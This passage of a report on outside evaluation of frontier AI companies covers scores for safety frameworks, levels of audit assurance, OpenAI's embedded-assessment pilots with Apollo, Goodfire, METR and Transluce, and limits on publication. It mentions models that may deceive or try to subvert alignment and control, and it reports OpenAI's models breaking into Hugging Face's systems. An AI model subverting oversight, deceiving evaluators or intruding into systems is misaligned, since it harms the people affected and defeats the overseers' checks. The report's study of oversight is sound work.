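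### What companies promise in advance

Companies could commit to outside scrutiny in their safety frameworks, but most commit to little in them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. For each of the 780 scores, they gave the supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

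They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risk, including monitoring against preset thresholds | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risk | 17% | 39% |
| Whole framework | 18% | 54% |

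The gap is widest in governance, where companies can adopt practices from other industries without waiting for research. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described in detail a role like that of an executive responsible for risk.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated way to measure them. The invented developer's 40% limit may be wrong, but an outsider can check whether 34% is below it. Phrases such as "may consider" also make it hard to show that a company has broken a promise, which matters more now that state laws penalise companies for not following their own frameworks.

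These scores measure documents, so a company that shares a lot with evaluators but promises little in writing would score poorly. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, through an earlier proposal that one of the study's contributors helped write. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. The 54% is harder to excuse, because each practice behind it is already in use at one or more AI companies.

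### Four levels of assurance

A reader who learns that outsiders "assessed" a model also needs to know how far they had to take the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to express this:

| Level | What the auditor can conclude, and from what | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly conclusions about a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best of current practice; recommended for all frontier developers |
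| AAL-2 | Broader conclusions about the company's risks, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Conclusions across the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

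Auditors should get more access as an audit's level and scope increase. This could include access to a model's internals, its training, the company's use of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. At AAL-1, an auditor of the invented developer might confirm that the 200 recorded results add up to 34%. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview the tester who wanted more tasks. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to rule out that the company had run the test five times and hidden four of the results, which nobody can do yet.

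Brundage and colleagues also want audits to be traceable and, where feasible, automated and reproducible, so that each audit leaves a record others can check. Auditors should state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding should lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For example, a finding about snapshot 0312 would lapse once the company began selling 0319, unless the auditor had established that the difference didn't matter.

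The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already do this kind of work and could benefit from more demand for it. The paper notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" after the company's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors on 22 September, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises them. The company wants assessors to examine its *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that it manages the risks of an activity adequately, and to check whether staff kept to the conditions in them. It also wants assessors to attack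 its safeguards with "grey box" access, meaning partial knowledge of how a system works inside. OpenAI would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

Much of the material that assessors are supposed to review may not exist yet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, but described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

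On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The details below come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the long quotations from OpenAI and Apollo in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Question | Access | What it will publish |
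|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to subvert attempts to align or control them, and would anyone notice? | Six people for four months; initially selected models, training data, test results, flagged behaviour and some researchers | Two reports, including the questions it couldn't assess |
| Goodfire | What do models' internals reveal about problems in training? | Researchers inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's own software | Lessons as the work proceeds; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |
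| METR | Did the largest reinforcement-learning run so far produce misbehaviour that OpenAI missed? | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records; METR sets the priorities | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour? | Six weeks on site; a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety-case documents | A report on released models only |

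Transluce's assignment is the closest to this report's subject because its staff can read OpenAI's tests together with the transcripts they produced. They should therefore be able to regrade some stored runs, and they may also use some of their own tests. They can re-run OpenAI's tests in full only if OpenAI allows it. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

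These pilots probably fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale. The assessors see far more than evaluators usually do, but each has one narrow assignment, and OpenAI controls the boundaries.

Critics focused on those limits. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired from its safety staff, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

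OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims under review. That is a fair answer if those are the right claims to review. An assessor judging whether a test was sound needs its transcripts more than the staff's messages. But people often mention a problem to a colleague long before anyone documents it, and an outsider who can't hear those conversations may not know which transcripts to open.

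### Who decides what the public reads

OpenAI's 2025 account of external testing includes excerpts from its contracts. Outsiders had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Confidential information included the contract's terms and the outputs of any "version or snapshot" still unreleased on the proposed publication date. If the invented developer used the same wording, an evaluator who tested snapshot 0312 would need permission to publish the results even after 0319 went on sale.

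OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that sensitive access requires strict security. It is also reasonable to ask for time to fix a fault before publication, because describing a jailbreak that still works is dangerous. None of these reasons justifies removing a finding because it is embarrassing, and the November terms are better on this point. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control of its report, and the unredacted version goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

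Two restrictions could still hide important results. Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

The rule about conversations makes a written record more valuable. Suppose an assessor under the same terms learned that one of the invented developer's testers had wanted 200 more tasks. If the tester had only mentioned this over lunch, the developer could decline to confirm it. A record of the objection in the decision file would give the assessor independent evidence, though the developer might still try to redact it.

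OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, but this is a smaller problem than one might expect because OpenAI says payment never depends on the results. Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. But Transluce hopes for broader access in 2027, and an evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to soften its criticism. Goodfire's position is more unusual because it writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. Its work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders little to check.

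### Early access for the UK institute

A government can also hinder outside evaluation. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the UK's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that the request was meant to ensure that US systems were secure before partners received the models.

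The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The institute also tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. If a model is released during even a short interruption, the institute loses the chance to influence that release. It could still repeat the company's tests afterwards if it had a good record of them and the tested snapshot.

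### Standards for evaluators' own work

Outside evaluators' reports need as much detail as developers' reports. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose enough for others to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, to replicate it. In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to report the claim, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for cheating, refusals and broken tasks, as far as security and confidentiality allow. It also asks them to run at least a baseline with Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, so that they don't underestimate what customers' versions can do.

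These are sensible requests, and developers could apply them to their own system cards, which often leave out basic settings.

The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators, which a standard for reports doesn't cover. Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare how much freedom each one had, and a company that offered worse terms than its competitors would have to explain why.

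### Whether companies act on the findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for signs that outside evaluations change anything. It identified 1,120 findings in 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might pose a safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks, and 179 of those met the study's criteria for significant risk.

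For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to link it publicly to the finding. The study documented some use in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

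Companies may have acted on some of the findings in the 86%, because a company that quietly fixed a fault, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not responding. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, they would have acted on 57% of the significant findings, and outsiders couldn't tell which ones. A public response also doesn't prove that a fault is gone, especially if outsiders can't properly test the fix, as happened with GPT-5.5.

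The study recommends formal procedures for response, remediation and follow-up, like those in the food, drug and transport industries. Even before such procedures exist, developers could list in each system card the significant findings that outsiders reported, what the company did about each one, and whether the outsiders had a chance to test the fix. OpenAI did most of this for gpt-oss.
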